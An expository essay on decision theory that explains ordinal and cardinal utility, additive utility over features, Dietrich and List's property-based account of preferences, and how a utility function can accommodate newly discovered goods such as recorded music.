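# Utility functions over items and features, and how they take in new discoveries

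## What a utility function is defined over

A utility function assigns a number to each of the things an agent could end up with, and gives larger numbers to the things the agent prefers. Economists use utility functions to describe what consumers buy, decision theorists to work out which risks are worth taking, and moral philosophers to reason about welfare. They define these functions over different things, including complete states of the world, baskets of groceries, sums of money and years of life. The choice is often a matter of convenience, but it matters when someone asks what a single part of a world is worth, or discovers something the function doesn't cover.

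Both problems came up in one comment thread on an online forum about rationality. One participant complained that human preferences would need an extremely complex utility function, and that people ignore this when they ask each other what utility they assign to a firm handshake. A second saw nothing wrong with the question. World states, on this view, are compounds of items and features, each of which adds some weight to the total. A world with firm handshakes differs from a world without them, if only slightly, and the question is how much the difference counts. A third participant thought the question made almost no sense. The thing to do was to compare the possible worlds that a decision might lead to, and to bring in numbers only when a calculation needed them. The defender of handshakes then asked how anyone who considers only world states can deal with novel discoveries. How would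 a hunter-gatherer fit category theory, the branch of mathematics that studies structures through the maps between them, into a utility function? (Another reply, that one can value novelty itself, belongs with the discussion of variety further on.)

### What the numbers measure

An agent prefers one option to another if it would choose the first over the second, and is indifferent if either would do. If the agent can compare any two options and its comparisons never run in a circle, then, at least for a finite list of options, we can give preferred options higher numbers and equally good options the same number. Numbers that represent only this order are called ordinal utilities. *Utilities*, an introductory textbook chapter, describes two friends, Alice and Bob, choosing among four books. Both like book A best, are indifferent between B and C, and like D least. Alice writes down 4, 3, 3,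 1 and Bob writes 4, 2, 2, 1. Alice may mean that the middle books are nearly as good as the best one, but the two lists are equivalent as ordinal utilities because they put the books in the same order.

Cardinal utilities also represent the size of the gaps between outcomes, and the standard way to measure those gaps is to offer lotteries, which are sets of outcomes with stated probabilities. For example, Alice prefers A to B and B to C. We offer her a choice between B for certain and a lottery of 100 tickets, 50 of which win A and 50 of which win C. If she prefers B, we switch some tickets from C to A and ask again; if she prefers the lottery, we switch some from A to C. Suppose she is indifferent when 75 tickets win A and 25 win C.

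To turn this into a number, multiply the utility of each prize by its probability and add the results. The sum is the lottery's expected utility. Put C at 0 and A at 1. Since Alice is indifferent between B and the lottery, the two must have the same utility:

u(B) = 0.75 × u(A) + 0.25 × u(C) = 0.75 × 1 + 0.25 × 0 = 0.75.

Nothing about Alice forced the choice of 0 and 1. If C stays at 0 and A goes to 8, B comes out at 6. With C at 20 and A at 100, B comes out at 80. In general, one can replace every utility u by a·u + b, where a is any positive number and b any number at all. The expected utility of every lottery then changes in the same way, because the probabilities add up to one, and so no choice between lotteries changes. The choice of b moves the zero and the choice of a sets the unit. The chapter glosses the result as Alice desiring B 75 per cent as much as A, but that holds only while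 C sits at zero; on the scale from 20 to 100 the figure would be 80 per cent. The fact about Alice that survives every change of scale is a ratio of differences:

(u(B) − u(C)) / (u(A) − u(C)) = 0.75.

B lies three quarters of the way up from C to A. Temperature scales work the same way. Celsius and Fahrenheit have different zero points and degrees of different sizes, but the ratio between two rises in temperature is the same on both scales.

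Some scales fix the two free choices by convention. The quality-adjusted life-year, a unit for valuing medical treatments, sets death at zero and a year in perfect health at one. This convention does not make different people's numbers comparable. If Alice and Bob accept exactly the same lottery, that does not show whether Bob loves his favourite of the four books or only finds it less dull than the others.

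Cardinal utilities over outcomes determine how an agent ranks gambles, which ordinal utilities can't do. *Utilities* uses the square root of a sum of money as a toy utility function. This function and the sum itself both rank more money above less, so they are interchangeable as ordinal utilities. A coin toss between 400 dollars and nothing has an average prize of 200 dollars, but its expected utility under the square root function is half of 20, or 10, which is the utility of 100 dollars. An agent with this function would take 200 dollars for certain (utility about 14.1) over the toss, whereas an agent whose utility equals the money would be indifferent.

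A participant in the thread mocked entries such as "Slice of Cheesecake = 32 UTILS". Such an entry is meaningless on its own, because nobody has specified the zero point or the size of one util. The same is true of a number assigned to a firm handshake. A meaningful question compares differences in utility, such as how much adding a firm handshake to a world changes its utility compared with adding a slice of cheesecake. It is harder to say whether the answer is the same for every starting world.

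### Outcomes, consequences and bundles

John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern's *Theory of Games and Economic Behavior* (1944) gave the lottery method its foundation. In its modern textbook form, their theorem starts from an agent who ranks lotteries over a set of outcomes. The ranking must be complete and free of cycles, and it must also satisfy continuity and independence. Continuity requires that for any A, B and C in that order of preference, some mixture of A and C is exactly as good as B. Alice's procedure relied on this condition. Independence requires that if the agent prefers one lottery to another, mixing both with the same third lottery in the same proportion does not reverse the preference. If the ranking meets all these conditions, there is a utility function on the outcomes such that the agent always prefers the lottery with the higher expected utility. Only the function's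 zero and unit can be chosen freely.

The theorem allows an outcome to be anything, from a tin of soup to the entire future of the universe, but the description of an outcome has to include whatever the agent cares about. *Utilities* describes a friend who asks for help with moving flat. People often agree, expecting the friend to return the favour. If the friend then offers two dollars an hour as well, many will feel insulted, even though on paper they gain money and lose nothing. A model that recorded only hours and dollars would misrepresent these people's preferences, so it needs a more detailed description of the outcomes.

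Leonard Savage, in *The Foundations of Statistics* (1954), dropped the assumption that the agent is given the probabilities. He worked with states of the world, which settle whatever the agent is uncertain about; consequences, which are what happens to the agent; and acts, which assign a consequence to each state. In his best-known example, a cook has broken five good eggs into a bowl and has a sixth that may be rotten. The states are "good" and "rotten". The cook can break the egg into the bowl, break it into a saucer to inspect it, or throw it away, and the consequences include a six-egg omelette, a six-egg omelette with a saucer to wash, and no omelette with five good eggs destroyed. Utility attaches to the consequences, while states have probabilities but no utility of their own. The phrase "world state" can therefore mislead, because a Savage state doesn't specify what the cook does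 or what the cook gets as a result. The world states in the forum thread specify everything the agent cares about, so they are closer to Savage's consequences, described as fully as possible. Richard Jeffrey later attached both probability and value to propositions, as a separate section below explains.

In consumer theory, a utility function is defined over bundles of goods. A bundle is a list of quantities, one for each good on the market, such as two loaves of bread and three litres of milk. Ordinal utility is enough here, because predicting which affordable bundle a shopper will pick requires only the shopper's ranking of the bundles. The theory assumes that everything outside the bundle stays fixed while the shopper chooses. Someone who learns the word "utility" from economics therefore learns it as the utility of goods, and may find it odd to hear that only worlds have utility.

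People commonly use narrower functions than these. *distinctions when discussing utility functions*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, gives examples of "partial utility functions". One assigns each kind of animal the value that donors should put on a year of its life, and another assigns each of a set of charitable projects a value based on how valuable it seemed. These functions aren't meant as complete accounts of what matters, but they are useful as long as the rest of the world stays roughly as it was when the values were assigned.

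### Items as a special case of worlds

Suppose that an agent cares about n items, each of which a world either has or lacks. Write xᵢ(w) = 1 if world w has item i, and xᵢ(w) = 0 if it does not. A function that gives every item a fixed weight then has the form

U(w) = c + a₁x₁(w) + a₂x₂(w) + … + aₙxₙ(w),

where aᵢ is the weight of item i and c is the utility of a world with none of the items. Put in a world and out comes a number, so this is a utility function on worlds like any other.

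Not every utility function on worlds can be written as a weighted sum over items. With three items there are eight possible worlds, and an unrestricted function can assign any number to each, while a weighted sum has only four numbers to set: three weights and the starting value c. With ten items the counts are 1,024 and 11. One participant in the thread made this point to the defender of handshakes, who had suggested that considering only whole worlds was an oversimplification. Functions that weigh items are a subset of the utility functions on worlds, so any oversimplification comes from using weights.

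Everyone in the dispute can therefore score whole worlds, but they disagree over whether an item adds the same amount to the score wherever it turns up. The critics feared that the functions that are easy to think about are absurdly simple. If firmness of handshake is the only term in the sum, then the best universe is one packed with firm handshakes. But that absurdity comes from leaving out everything else that people value, and a sum with thousands of terms would be less prone to it. Another participant objected that the possibility of arbitrarily complex functions is no reason to reject a simple kind, since almost any format for storing information can hold something arbitrarily complex. That seems right. How well a short formula models an agent's preferences depends on whether they have the matching structure, which can be tested using only the agent's choices.

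### Three kinds of discovery

The hunter-gatherer is a problem for both camps. A list of weights drawn up before anyone had thought of category theory has no entry for it. A function on whole worlds does assign values to worlds in which people prove theorems about categories, but only because its domain is defined to include every possible world. If the function is supposed to represent what an actual hunter-gatherer prefers, it can cover only what he is able to rank, and nobody can offer him a lottery whose prize he cannot conceive of.

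Most discoveries don't raise this difficulty. A hunter who hears that the herd has gone north learns which of several familiar possibilities is true. This changes the probabilities, and therefore the best plan, but not the utility of each outcome. The discoveries that do raise the difficulty are of three kinds, which require different fixes.

A new item may have only familiar features. A forager who finds an unknown fruit can taste it, see whether it is filling and judge how hard it is to gather. If the forager's utility function already scores sweetness, nourishment and effort, it can score the fruit once these are known, and the forager doesn't need to value anything new.

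The discovery may instead be an outcome that the agent had never conceived of and that no combination of familiar features captures. The old function assigns it no utility, so the agent has to extend the function to a larger set of outcomes. The old outcomes can keep their utilities, but whether they should is a separate question.

It is unclear which of these category theory belongs to. *Objections to Coherent Extrapolated Volition* makes a similar comparison while arguing against Eliezer Yudkowsky's proposal to work out what humanity would want if it knew more and thought faster. The essay compares a forager who cares about hunting and becoming chief with a computer scientist who wants to know whether a large random board in Conway's Game of Life, a grid of cells that switch on and off by fixed rules, would end up empty. According to the essay, each wants what his circumstances have taught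 him to want, and knowledge itself creates new final goals. A commenter replied that few mathematicians want such an answer for its own sake. They enjoy the puzzle or want the status that comes with publishing, so going from feeding a tribe to proving theorems need not involve a fundamental change in priorities. If the commenter is right, category theory is like the fruit, an unfamiliar source of things that foragers already value. But the commenter offers no evidence about what motivates mathematicians, and some may well want to understand a structure for its own sake, which would be a value missing from the forager's list.

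The essay also remarks that being able to get meat from a supermarket changes the value of hunting. The utility function can stay the same when this happens. If the forager hunted for the meat, hunting was a means of getting it, and an easier means removes the reason to hunt without changing how much the forager values meat.

The last kind of discovery shows that the old description of the world was wrong. Suppose a forager values the river spirit's favour for its own sake and takes a mild flood as a sign of it. She then learns that the floods follow the melting of snow in the mountains and that there is no spirit. One of the terms in her utility function now refers to nothing in any world she still thinks she might be living in. Adding an entry for snowmelt would not fix this. She has to decide whether the old value was about something that does exist, such as the river or the customs of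 the people who live beside it, or whether to drop it.

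## Why a ranking of whole worlds does not fix the value of their parts

An agent that has ranked every world it can conceive of has already taken handshakes, music and everything else it cares about into account. An observer still cannot work out the value of each item from the ranking, because different sets of weights can produce the same ranking of the known worlds but different rankings once something new is discovered. This can happen because the ranking gives no distances between worlds, because some features may always have occurred together, and because the ranking does not identify the features that the agent is responding to.

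### Order without distances

An agent cares about two items, a and b, and its utility is the sum of their weights. The table compares two sets of weights. Its last two rows add an item c, which the agent discovers later.

| World | a = 5, b = 1, c = 3 | a = 4, b = 3, c = 3.5 |
|---|---|---|
| a and b | 6 | 7 |
| a only | 5 | 4 |
| b only | 1 | 3 |
| neither | 0 | 0 |
| c only | 3 | 3.5 |
| b and c | 4 | 6.5 |

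Both columns put the four old worlds in the same order. Any other positive weights would too, as long as a's is larger than b's, so b could be worth almost as much as a or almost nothing.

The agent now discovers c and finds that c alone is better than b alone and worse than a alone. Whether it should exchange a for b and c together depends on the weights. With the first set it should not, because b and c add up to 4 and a is worth 5. With the second set it should, because b and c add up to 6.5 and a is worth 4. Even keeping the first set's weights for a and b does not determine the answer, because c could weigh 4.5 and still lie between them, and b and c would then add up to 5.5, which is more than a is worth.

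Once the agent has made this choice, an observer knows whether b and c together outweigh a. Further comparisons narrow the range of possible weights. But if the agent is never exactly indifferent, a finite number of comparisons always leaves a range, because each shows only that one sum is larger than another, and slightly different weights would produce the same choices. Exact ties are more informative. If an agent is indifferent between b and c, and also between a and the two together, it must give a exactly twice the weight of b.

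Choices involving lotteries can show how far apart the worlds are in utility, which a ranking leaves out. Suppose the agent can have either a for certain or a 70 per cent chance of a and b together, with nothing otherwise. Under the first weights, the lottery has an expected utility of 0.7 × 6 = 4.2, so the agent chooses a, which is worth 5. Under the second weights, the lottery has an expected utility of 0.7 × 7 = 4.9, so the agent chooses it over a, which is worth 4.

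### Features that never came apart

Before sound recording, and leaving aside music boxes and barrel organs, people who heard music were in the presence of players. Imagine a listener from that time who puts a world with music and players at 10, a world with neither at 0, and a world with a good dinner but no music at 6. Lotteries have confirmed these distances. If m is the weight of music and p the weight of the players' presence, all that anyone can conclude is that

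m + p = 10.

Someone who cares only about the sound has m = 10 and p = 0. Someone who comes mainly for the company might have m = 2 and p = 8, and someone who dislikes having strangers in the house might have m = 12 and p = −2. All three would make the same choices among the old worlds and lotteries over them, because each of those worlds contains either both features or neither.

Then somebody invents the phonograph, and the listener has to choose between an evening with recorded music, worth m, and an evening with a good dinner. The listener prefers the recording if m is 10 or 12, and the dinner if m is 2. If m is 12, the recording is even better than the concert. The old ranking is compatible with all three values of m. Statisticians have the same trouble when two explanatory variables always move together. The data determine the variables' joint effect but not their separate effects,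 and more data of the same sort doesn't help. Statisticians need a case in which one variable changes and the other doesn't.

Features can also be tied together less completely. In *A reason-based theory of rational choice* (2013), the economist Franz Dietrich and the philosopher Christian List describe a market with three cars, each of which has exactly two of three features. The Monster Hummer is fast and big, the Sports Beetle is fast and environmentally friendly, and the Family Hybrid is big and environmentally friendly.

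Suppose a buyer assigns the cars utilities of 10, 7 and 5. Each utility is the sum of two weights and a starting value, which is the utility of a car with none of the features. If the starting value is 0, the weights are 6 for speed, 4 for size and 1 for environmental friendliness. If it is 4, they are 4, 2 and −1. The buyer's utilities therefore determine that speed is worth 2 more than size, and size 3 more than environmental friendliness, but not whether environmental friendliness is good or bad in itself. A new car that is only fast has a utility of 6 with the first weights, which makes it worse than the Beetle, and 8 with the second, which makes it better.

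### Different features behind one ranking

So far the observer has known which features to weigh. In *Dietrich and List on reasons*, the philosopher Wolfgang Schwarz gives an example where the observer doesn't. You prefer coffee to peppermint tea because of the taste, but the coffee always comes in red cups and the tea in blue ones. An observer could give the taste of coffee a weight of 3 and the red cup a weight of 0, or the other way round, and correctly predict your preference either way. If the cups were swapped, the two weightings would give opposite predictions.

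Changing the cups would easily settle this case. In other cases, the ambiguity remains even when the agent has met every combination of features and has a cardinal utility for each. Suppose someone in a cold room assigns 0 to having neither a heater nor a blanket, 4 to having only one of them, and 6 to having both. We can describe this by giving the heater and the blanket 4 each and subtracting 2 when they occur together. We can also use different features, giving 4 to having some source of warmth and 2 more to having a second source. Both descriptions reproduce all four utilities.

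The two descriptions differ when someone brings in a hot-water bottle. On the first, the bottle is a new item with no weight yet. On the second, it is worth 4 to a person with no other source of warmth and 2 to a person with only a blanket. So whether a discovery brings a new value or only a new source of an old one can depend on how we describe what the agent already cared about. This is part of what makes the hunter-gatherer's case so hard to classify.

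Moral theories have the same difficulty. Dietrich and List (2017), in *What Matters and How it Matters*, represent a moral theory by which properties matter in a given context and how they matter. Two theories can then permit the same acts for different reasons. Dietrich and List call this the "underdetermination of moral theory by deontic content", where a theory's deontic content is its verdicts on what one may or must do.

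### Preferences built from properties

Decision theorists usually take a preference between two options as given. If we ask why someone became a teacher and not a banker, they can say only that the person preferred teaching. Dietrich and List want to explain that preference. Perhaps this person sees teaching as contributing to society and promoting learning, sees banking as making money and supporting the economic status quo, and ranks the first combination of properties above the second.

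The formal version, in Dietrich and List (2012), *Where do preferences come from*, starts with a set of alternatives, which can be whole worlds, and a set of properties that each alternative has or lacks. At any given time only some of the properties affect the agent's preferences. Dietrich and List call these the motivationally salient properties and write M for the set of them. The agent also has a weighing relation, which ranks combinations of properties. The agent likes alternative x at least as much as alternative y exactly when

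{properties in M that x has} ≥ {properties in M that y has},

where ≥ means "ranks at least as high in the weighing relation".

Their example is a choice among four cakes, which are sweet or not and healthy or not. Suppose that the weighing relation is

{sweet, healthy} > {healthy} > {sweet} > nothing.

If both properties are salient, the agent likes the sweet and healthy cake best, then the healthy one that isn't sweet, then the sweet one that isn't healthy, and the remaining cake least. If only sweetness is salient, the two sweet cakes tie for first place and the other two tie for last. If neither is salient, the agent is indifferent among all four. Preferences can therefore change while the weighing relation stays the same. For example, someone who has had gallstones may start choosing food by whether it is healthy and stop caring whether it tastes rich.

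This representation rests on two conditions. The agent must be indifferent between alternatives that have the same salient properties. And if another property becomes salient, the agent's preference between two alternatives that both lack it must not change. For example, if a diner starts to care whether a restaurant serves Bordeaux, his preference between two restaurants without wine should stay the same. Dietrich and List consider a diner who seems to violate the second condition. He used to prefer McDonald's to an organic vegan restaurant that serves no alcohol, but the thought of Bordeaux reverses his preference. They reply that another property, sophisticated food, must have become salient at the same time, and the vegan restaurant has it. This reply preserves the condition, but it also shows that whether a case counts as a violation depends heavily on which properties one is willing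 to add.

Dietrich and List prove that these two conditions hold exactly when a single weighing relation generates the agent's preferences in every motivational state. (The theorem assumes that if two sets of properties can each be salient, so can the set of properties they share.) The relation ranks combinations of properties and gives no weight to any single property. It is also unique only for pairs of combinations that appear as the salient properties of two available alternatives in the same motivational state, because the agent's preferences don't determine how other pairs compare.

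In the music example, a concert has both music and players, and silence has neither. If the listener sometimes finds only the music salient, a preference for the concert at those times shows that music alone ranks above nothing. But no motivational state lets the listener compare music alone with music and players together, because no alternative offers music without players. So even if we knew the listener's preferences in every state, we could not tell whether a recording is as good as a concert.

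Missing combinations can even make the weighing relation cyclic. In Dietrich and List's car example, different pairs of features are salient at different times. When speed and size are salient, the buyer sees the Beetle as only fast and the Hybrid as only big, and prefers the Beetle. When size and environmental friendliness are salient, the buyer sees the Hummer as only big and the Beetle as only environmentally friendly, and prefers the Hummer. When environmental friendliness and speed are salient, the buyer sees the Hybrid as only environmentally friendly and the Hummer as only fast, and prefers the Hybrid. The buyer's order of the three cars is consistent in every state, but the weighing relation ranks speed above size, size above environmental friendliness, and environmental friendliness above speed. No assignment of weights can represent this cycle.

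The cycle becomes impossible if the market also has a separate car for each feature, with only that feature, and a car with none. A buyer to whom all three features are salient then has to rank those cars in a single order.

### What choices reveal

Dietrich and List (2016), in *Reason-based choice and context-dependence*, examine how much an observer can infer from people's choices about which properties are salient to them. They allow a property to depend on the context as well as on the option. For example, the same piece of cake may be the largest on one plate and the second largest on another, and a polite guest might take it only in the second case.

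Choices can show that a list of properties is too short. If two yoghurts share every property on the list and a shopper always takes the same one, the shopper must be responding to something not on it. A list can also be too long. If it includes a property such as "being this yoghurt on this occasion" for every option and every occasion, it fits any pattern of choices and so explains none of them. A bare ranking of worlds has a similar defect. Dietrich and List can reproduce such a ranking in their framework by giving each world one property, that of being that world, but then the only explanation of why the agent prefers a world is that it is that world.

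An observer can also use choices to show that a particular property matters, by comparing two choices that are alike except that one of the options has gained or lost the property. If the agent's decision changes, the property is salient, at least on occasions of that sort. Choosing moisturiser over sunscreen on a cloudy day is no evidence about whether protection from ultraviolet light matters to someone on a sunny day. For this test, Dietrich and List assume a wide range of choice situations, including ones that offer the same options without any given property. An observer could answer Schwarz's question this way by offering a blue cup of coffee. Before sound recording, nobody could run this test on music, because nobody could offer music without its players.

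Some rival explanations predict the same choices throughout the domain. Dietrich and List describe a man, Coco, who picks fruit from a basket at random unless the basket contains chocolate-covered fruit. Then the smell makes him hungry and he takes the largest piece. A natural explanation is that size becomes salient to him when there is chocolate. Another is that size and the presence of chocolate are always salient to him, and his weighing relation ranks large fruit above small only when chocolate is present. Both explanations predict the same choice from every basket. Dietrich and List prove that any explanation in which the salient properties vary has an equivalent in which they stay the same.

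To decide between such explanations, they suggest that the observer can prefer properties that make a visible difference to choices, ask people what they were thinking about, measure their neural responses, or look for the simplest account. Simplicity may not help much, because each explanation can be simpler in a different way. In Coco's case, the natural explanation has shorter lists that change with the basket, while the alternative has one longer list that never changes.

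Schwarz objects that Dietrich and List never explain what makes a property salient. They could define the salient properties as those that are the agent's reasons, but then they could not use salience to explain reasons. He otherwise likes their model, which he regards as a more flexible version of multi-attribute utility theory, an established method that scores options by their combinations of attributes. His objection seems right to me as a point about reasons. It also means that an observer cannot use the formalism to determine whether taste or cup colour belongs on the list of salient properties.

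### Predicting choices among new options

A preference relation predicts choices only among options that it already ranks. Properties let an observer also predict choices involving new options, because a new option may have a familiar combination of properties. Dietrich and List define three methods of prediction, each bolder than the last.

The cautious method makes a prediction only if the new situation offers exactly the same combinations of listed properties as one the observer has already seen. Its predictions are accurate as long as some explanation in terms of the listed properties accounts for the agent's choices in both old and new situations, even if the observer has settled on the wrong explanation.

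The semi-courageous method ignores differences between options that are irrelevant under the observer's explanation. If Bonnie has always taken the largest fruit in the basket, the method predicts that she will take the largest from a basket of unfamiliar fruit. The method is reliable only if the observer's explanation still works in new situations.

The courageous method also ignores differences in circumstances that, according to the explanation, don't affect which properties are salient. It can fail if a circumstance the observer has never seen does affect salience. For example, an observer who has never watched a shopper choose from a menu that includes luxury goods can't know whether those goods would change what the shopper cares about.

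For recorded music, the prediction depends on what was salient to the listener. If only the sound was salient, a recording and a concert look the same to them, and the bolder methods predict that someone who chose concerts over silence will also choose recordings over silence. If the players were salient as well, music without players is a new combination, and none of the three methods makes a prediction. Dietrich and List mention a further extension that makes a prediction whenever the weighing relation ranks one of the new combinations at the top. But the listener's old choices do not directly constrain how music alone ranks against a good dinner, so the observer would have to supply that part of the relation.

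Dietrich and List conclude that an explanation with no psychological basis is more likely to fail in new situations, because it fits the old ones by coincidence. For example, an explanation based on the red cup predicts perfectly only until the cups are changed.

### Known worlds and new ones

Much of this freedom disappears if the agent has a cardinal utility for every combination of the listed features. Suppose the listener has now tried everything and assigns 0 to silence, 1 to players who sit in the room without playing, 7 to recorded music and 10 to a concert. Music then adds 7 when there are no players in the room and 10 − 1 = 9 when there are. The players add 1 to silence and 10 − 7 = 3 to music. In general, the value a feature adds to a world is the world's utility with the feature minus its utility without it.

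These numbers determine how much each feature adds in each context, but they don't give either feature a single weight, because the amounts differ between contexts. They also don't determine which features to list, as the example of the heater and the blanket showed. The next section explains when a feature would add the same amount in every context, and the one after it covers interactions.

A defender of world states can reply that an agent doesn't need the weights to choose well among known worlds, and for a fixed set of alternatives this is correct. The weights (5, 1) and (4, 3) lead to the same choice from any selection of the four old worlds, and every way of splitting the 10 between music and players leads to the same choice among the old lotteries. Dietrich and List make a similar point in a footnote to the 2013 paper, where they write that the pairs of combinations their weighing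 relation leaves open "do not really matter from the perspective of the agent's rational choices".

But recorded music was not among the alternatives the listener had ranked. As with the hunter-gatherer, defining the function over all possible worlds doesn't help, because we can't tell from the listener's preferences among the old worlds which of these functions is theirs.

Another reply is that the old alternatives were too coarse: "music" was always an uncertain prospect covering several more detailed possibilities, including music without players, and the listener has merely learned which of them is on offer. Dietrich and List consider this strategy in the 2012 paper and argue that it doesn't work in general. Standard learning moves probability among possibilities that already had some. The listener would need to have given recorded music a probability above zero beforehand, which someone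 who had never conceived of it could not have done.

The defender's best option is to let the listener hear a recording and then rank it. This is a good way to extend a ranking, but the new judgement comes from hearing the recording, not from the old ranking. Edi Karni and Marie-Louise Vierø's theory, discussed in a later section, describes how an agent can add such a judgement while keeping the old values fixed. It is less helpful to someone who must decide whether to buy a phonograph before hearing one. That person has to value the parts of past concerts separately, by estimating how much of the pleasure came from the music and how much from the players.

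## When each item can be given its own weight

Anyone who prices a phonograph by splitting past concerts into music and company assumes that music adds the same amount to an evening whether or not the players are there. A utility function for which such assumptions hold throughout is additive. It has the form

u(x₁, x₂, …, xₙ) = f₁(x₁) + f₂(x₂) + … + fₙ(xₙ),

where xᵢ is the level of feature i in a world and fᵢ(xᵢ) is what that level contributes. If feature i is an item that a world has or lacks, fᵢ takes only two values, and the difference between them is the item's weight.

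Valuing each feature separately saves a lot of work. In an exercise from Fishburn (1970), *Utility Theory for Decision Making*, ten features with ten levels each make ten billion combinations, but only 100 levels need values. It works only if a given change in one feature is worth the same in every world.

### Counting one advantage several times

Even when the assumption is reasonable, a careless list of features can spoil the sum. Schwarz, in *Belief, Desire, and Rational Choice*, a textbook on decision theory, imagines someone choosing between two flats. Flat A is small and central and costs £800 a month. Flat B is larger, in the suburbs, and costs £600. The tenant scores the pros and cons:

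| | Flat A | Flat B |
|---|---|---|
| Location | +2 | −2 |
| Size | −1 | +3 |
| Cost | −3 | −1 |
| Total | −2 | 0 |

Flat B wins. The tenant then adds two lines, one for the commute and one for how late they can get up, each scoring +1 for A and −1 for B. Flat A now wins, with a total of 0 against −2 for B. But the tenant has learned nothing new about either flat, because the score for location already included the short commute and the extra sleep.

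Location and commute are therefore not independent in the way that an additive function requires. This kind of independence concerns how much a feature adds when the other listed features stay fixed. As Schwarz notes, it is not logical independence, because a good location and a short commute have no logical connection. Nor is it statistical independence, since central flats may well tend to cost more and it is still right to list location and cost separately. If the tenant wants a central flat only for the commute and the sleep, then between two flats with the same commute and the same getting-up time, location adds nothing. Its score should drop to zero once the other two lines are on the list, and the totals go back to −2 and 0.

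Someone who likes firm handshakes only as a sign of confidence, and who has already given confidence a weight, would make the same mistake by giving handshakes a weight too.

### Independence of every group of features

If an agent's utility function is additive, its preference between two worlds that differ only within one group of features doesn't depend on the levels of the other features. The terms for those other features are the same in both worlds, so they cancel. Decision theorists say that the group is preferentially independent of the rest. An observer can check this for any group from the agent's ranking alone.

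Checking the features one at a time isn't enough. *Multiattribute Auctions Based on Generalized Additive Independence* (2014) observes that buyers usually want more quantity and higher quality whatever the other attributes are, but that it is more demanding to require that trade-offs among several attributes never depend on the others. In *Lecture Notes on Separable Preferences*, Bergstrom gives the example of a commuter who needs ten gallons of petrol a week to drive to work. She prefers a car to a bicycle if she has the petrol, but prefers the bicycle if she doesn't, because the car won't move. Suppose she would still rather have more of each good whatever else she has, since even a car without petrol can shelter her from the rain. Then each good passes the test on its own, but cars and bicycles fail it as a group, so no additive function over the three goods can represent her preferences.

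In 1960 the economist Gérard Debreu proved that passing the test for every group is also sufficient for an additive utility function to exist, provided that at least three features matter to the agent and the agent's ranking is complete, free of cycles and continuous. Continuous means roughly that a small enough change to a world never reverses a strict preference. Any other additive function that represents the same ranking comes from multiplying all the terms by one positive number and adding a constant to each. Wakker and Zank (1999), in *State Dependent Expected Utility for Savage's State Space*, point out that the condition of passing the test for every group has many names. Consumer theorists call it strong separability, and in Savage's theory, where states of the world take the place of features, it is the sure-thing principle.

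The previous section showed that a ranking of worlds can leave the weights far from determined. The theorem gets uniqueness because continuity supplies exact ties. Suppose a tenant is indifferent between 40 square metres at £600 and 45 square metres at £690, and also between 40 square metres at £690 and 45 at £770, all in the same part of town. The same five extra square metres make up for both increases in rent, so going from £600 to £690 is exactly as bad for the tenant as going from £690 to £770. An observer can learn this without using lotteries and, by repeating the procedure with smaller steps, can measure the value of every level of rent as finely as necessary.

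The theorem requires many checks, since ten features have 1,022 groups, not counting the empty group and the group of all ten. The economist W. M. Gorman (1968), in *The Structure of Utility Functions*, showed that most of these checks are redundant. If two groups overlap, neither contains the other, and each is preferentially independent of everything outside it, then their union, their overlap, the remainder of each group and the two remainders taken together are also independent. For example, if the tenant's trade-offs between size and location don't depend on cost, and those between location and cost don't depend on size, then those between size and cost don't depend on location. It is therefore enough to arrange the features in a row and check each neighbouring pair, which takes nine checks for ten features. Gorman's result requires a strict form of independence, in which an improvement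 within a group always makes the world better and never leaves it equally good. *Notes on separable preferences* (1984) gives examples in which the result fails without this requirement.

Schwarz suggests that when a list of features fails the test, those features may not be what the agent ultimately cares about. This fits the commuter, who wants to get to work in comfort and values cars and petrol for the journeys they make possible. A list of journeys might pass where a list of goods fails (a later section takes up this way of valuing goods). But the suggestion doesn't guarantee that some informative list will pass. The trivial list from the previous section, which describes each world only as being that world, always passes, but it gives no weight to any part of a world.

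### Why two features need a further condition

If only two features matter, the only groups to check are the single features, and checking them establishes very little. Bergstrom considers a consumer whose preferences over quantities of two goods are those of the function

U(x₁, x₂) = x₁ + x₂ + x₁x₂².

More of either good is always better, so each is preferentially independent of the other. Now compare some bundles. One unit of each good has utility 3, and so do three units of the first good with none of the second. Three units of the first with two of the second have utility 17, and so do eight of the first with one of the second. If an additive function f₁ + f₂ represented the same preferences, these ties would give

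f₁(1) + f₂(1) = f₁(3) + f₂(0),
f₁(3) + f₂(2) = f₁(8) + f₂(1).

Adding the two lines and cancelling the terms common to both sides gives f₁(1) + f₂(2) = f₁(8) + f₂(0). The consumer would then have to be indifferent between one unit of the first good with two of the second, and eight units of the first with none of the second. But U assigns these bundles different values, 7 and 8.

The consumer violates double cancellation. This condition requires that if (x₁, x₂) is at least as good as (y₁, y₂), and (y₁, z₂) is at least as good as (z₁, x₂), then (x₁, z₂) is at least as good as (z₁, y₂). Debreu showed that for two features and continuous preferences, adding this condition yields an additive function. Wakker and Zank mention that the hexagon condition or the Thomsen condition can replace it.

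With three features, the hexagon condition follows from independence (*A Theory of Network Games Part 1*, 2026). We can see why the third feature helps by giving Bergstrom's consumer some money and assuming that every group of features is now independent. Here (1, 2, £c) means one unit of the first good, two of the second and £c. We assume the same two ties as before when there is no money, and choose £c to exactly make up for going from one unit of the second good to none.

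1. Since (1, 1, £0) is as good as (1, 0, £c), and also as good as (3, 0, £0), the last two are equally good. Two extra units of the first good are therefore worth £c as well.
2. Trade-offs between the first good and money don't depend on the second good, so (3, 2, £0) is as good as (1, 2, £c).
3. By the choice of £c, (8, 1, £0) is as good as (8, 0, £c).
4. But (3, 2, £0) and (8, 1, £0) are equally good, so (1, 2, £c) is as good as (8, 0, £c). Take away £c from both, and (1, 2) is as good as (8, 0).

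That is the tie that double cancellation requires. Money served as a common measure for changes in the two goods, but when there are only two features, there is no third to serve as that measure.

Some functions that don't look additive pass the test. Bergstrom's example is 1 + x₁ + x₂ + x₁x₂, which equals (1 + x₁)(1 + x₂). Its logarithm, log(1 + x₁) + log(1 + x₂), is additive and ranks all the bundles in the same order. Debreu's theorem therefore implies that some additive function represents the ranking, but the original utility function may not be additive. This difference matters when the choices involve lotteries.

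### Items that a world either has or lacks

Debreu's theorem doesn't cover handshakes, books or theorems about categories if each is either present in a world or absent from it. An agent can't reduce the amount of such an item until it exactly balances another.

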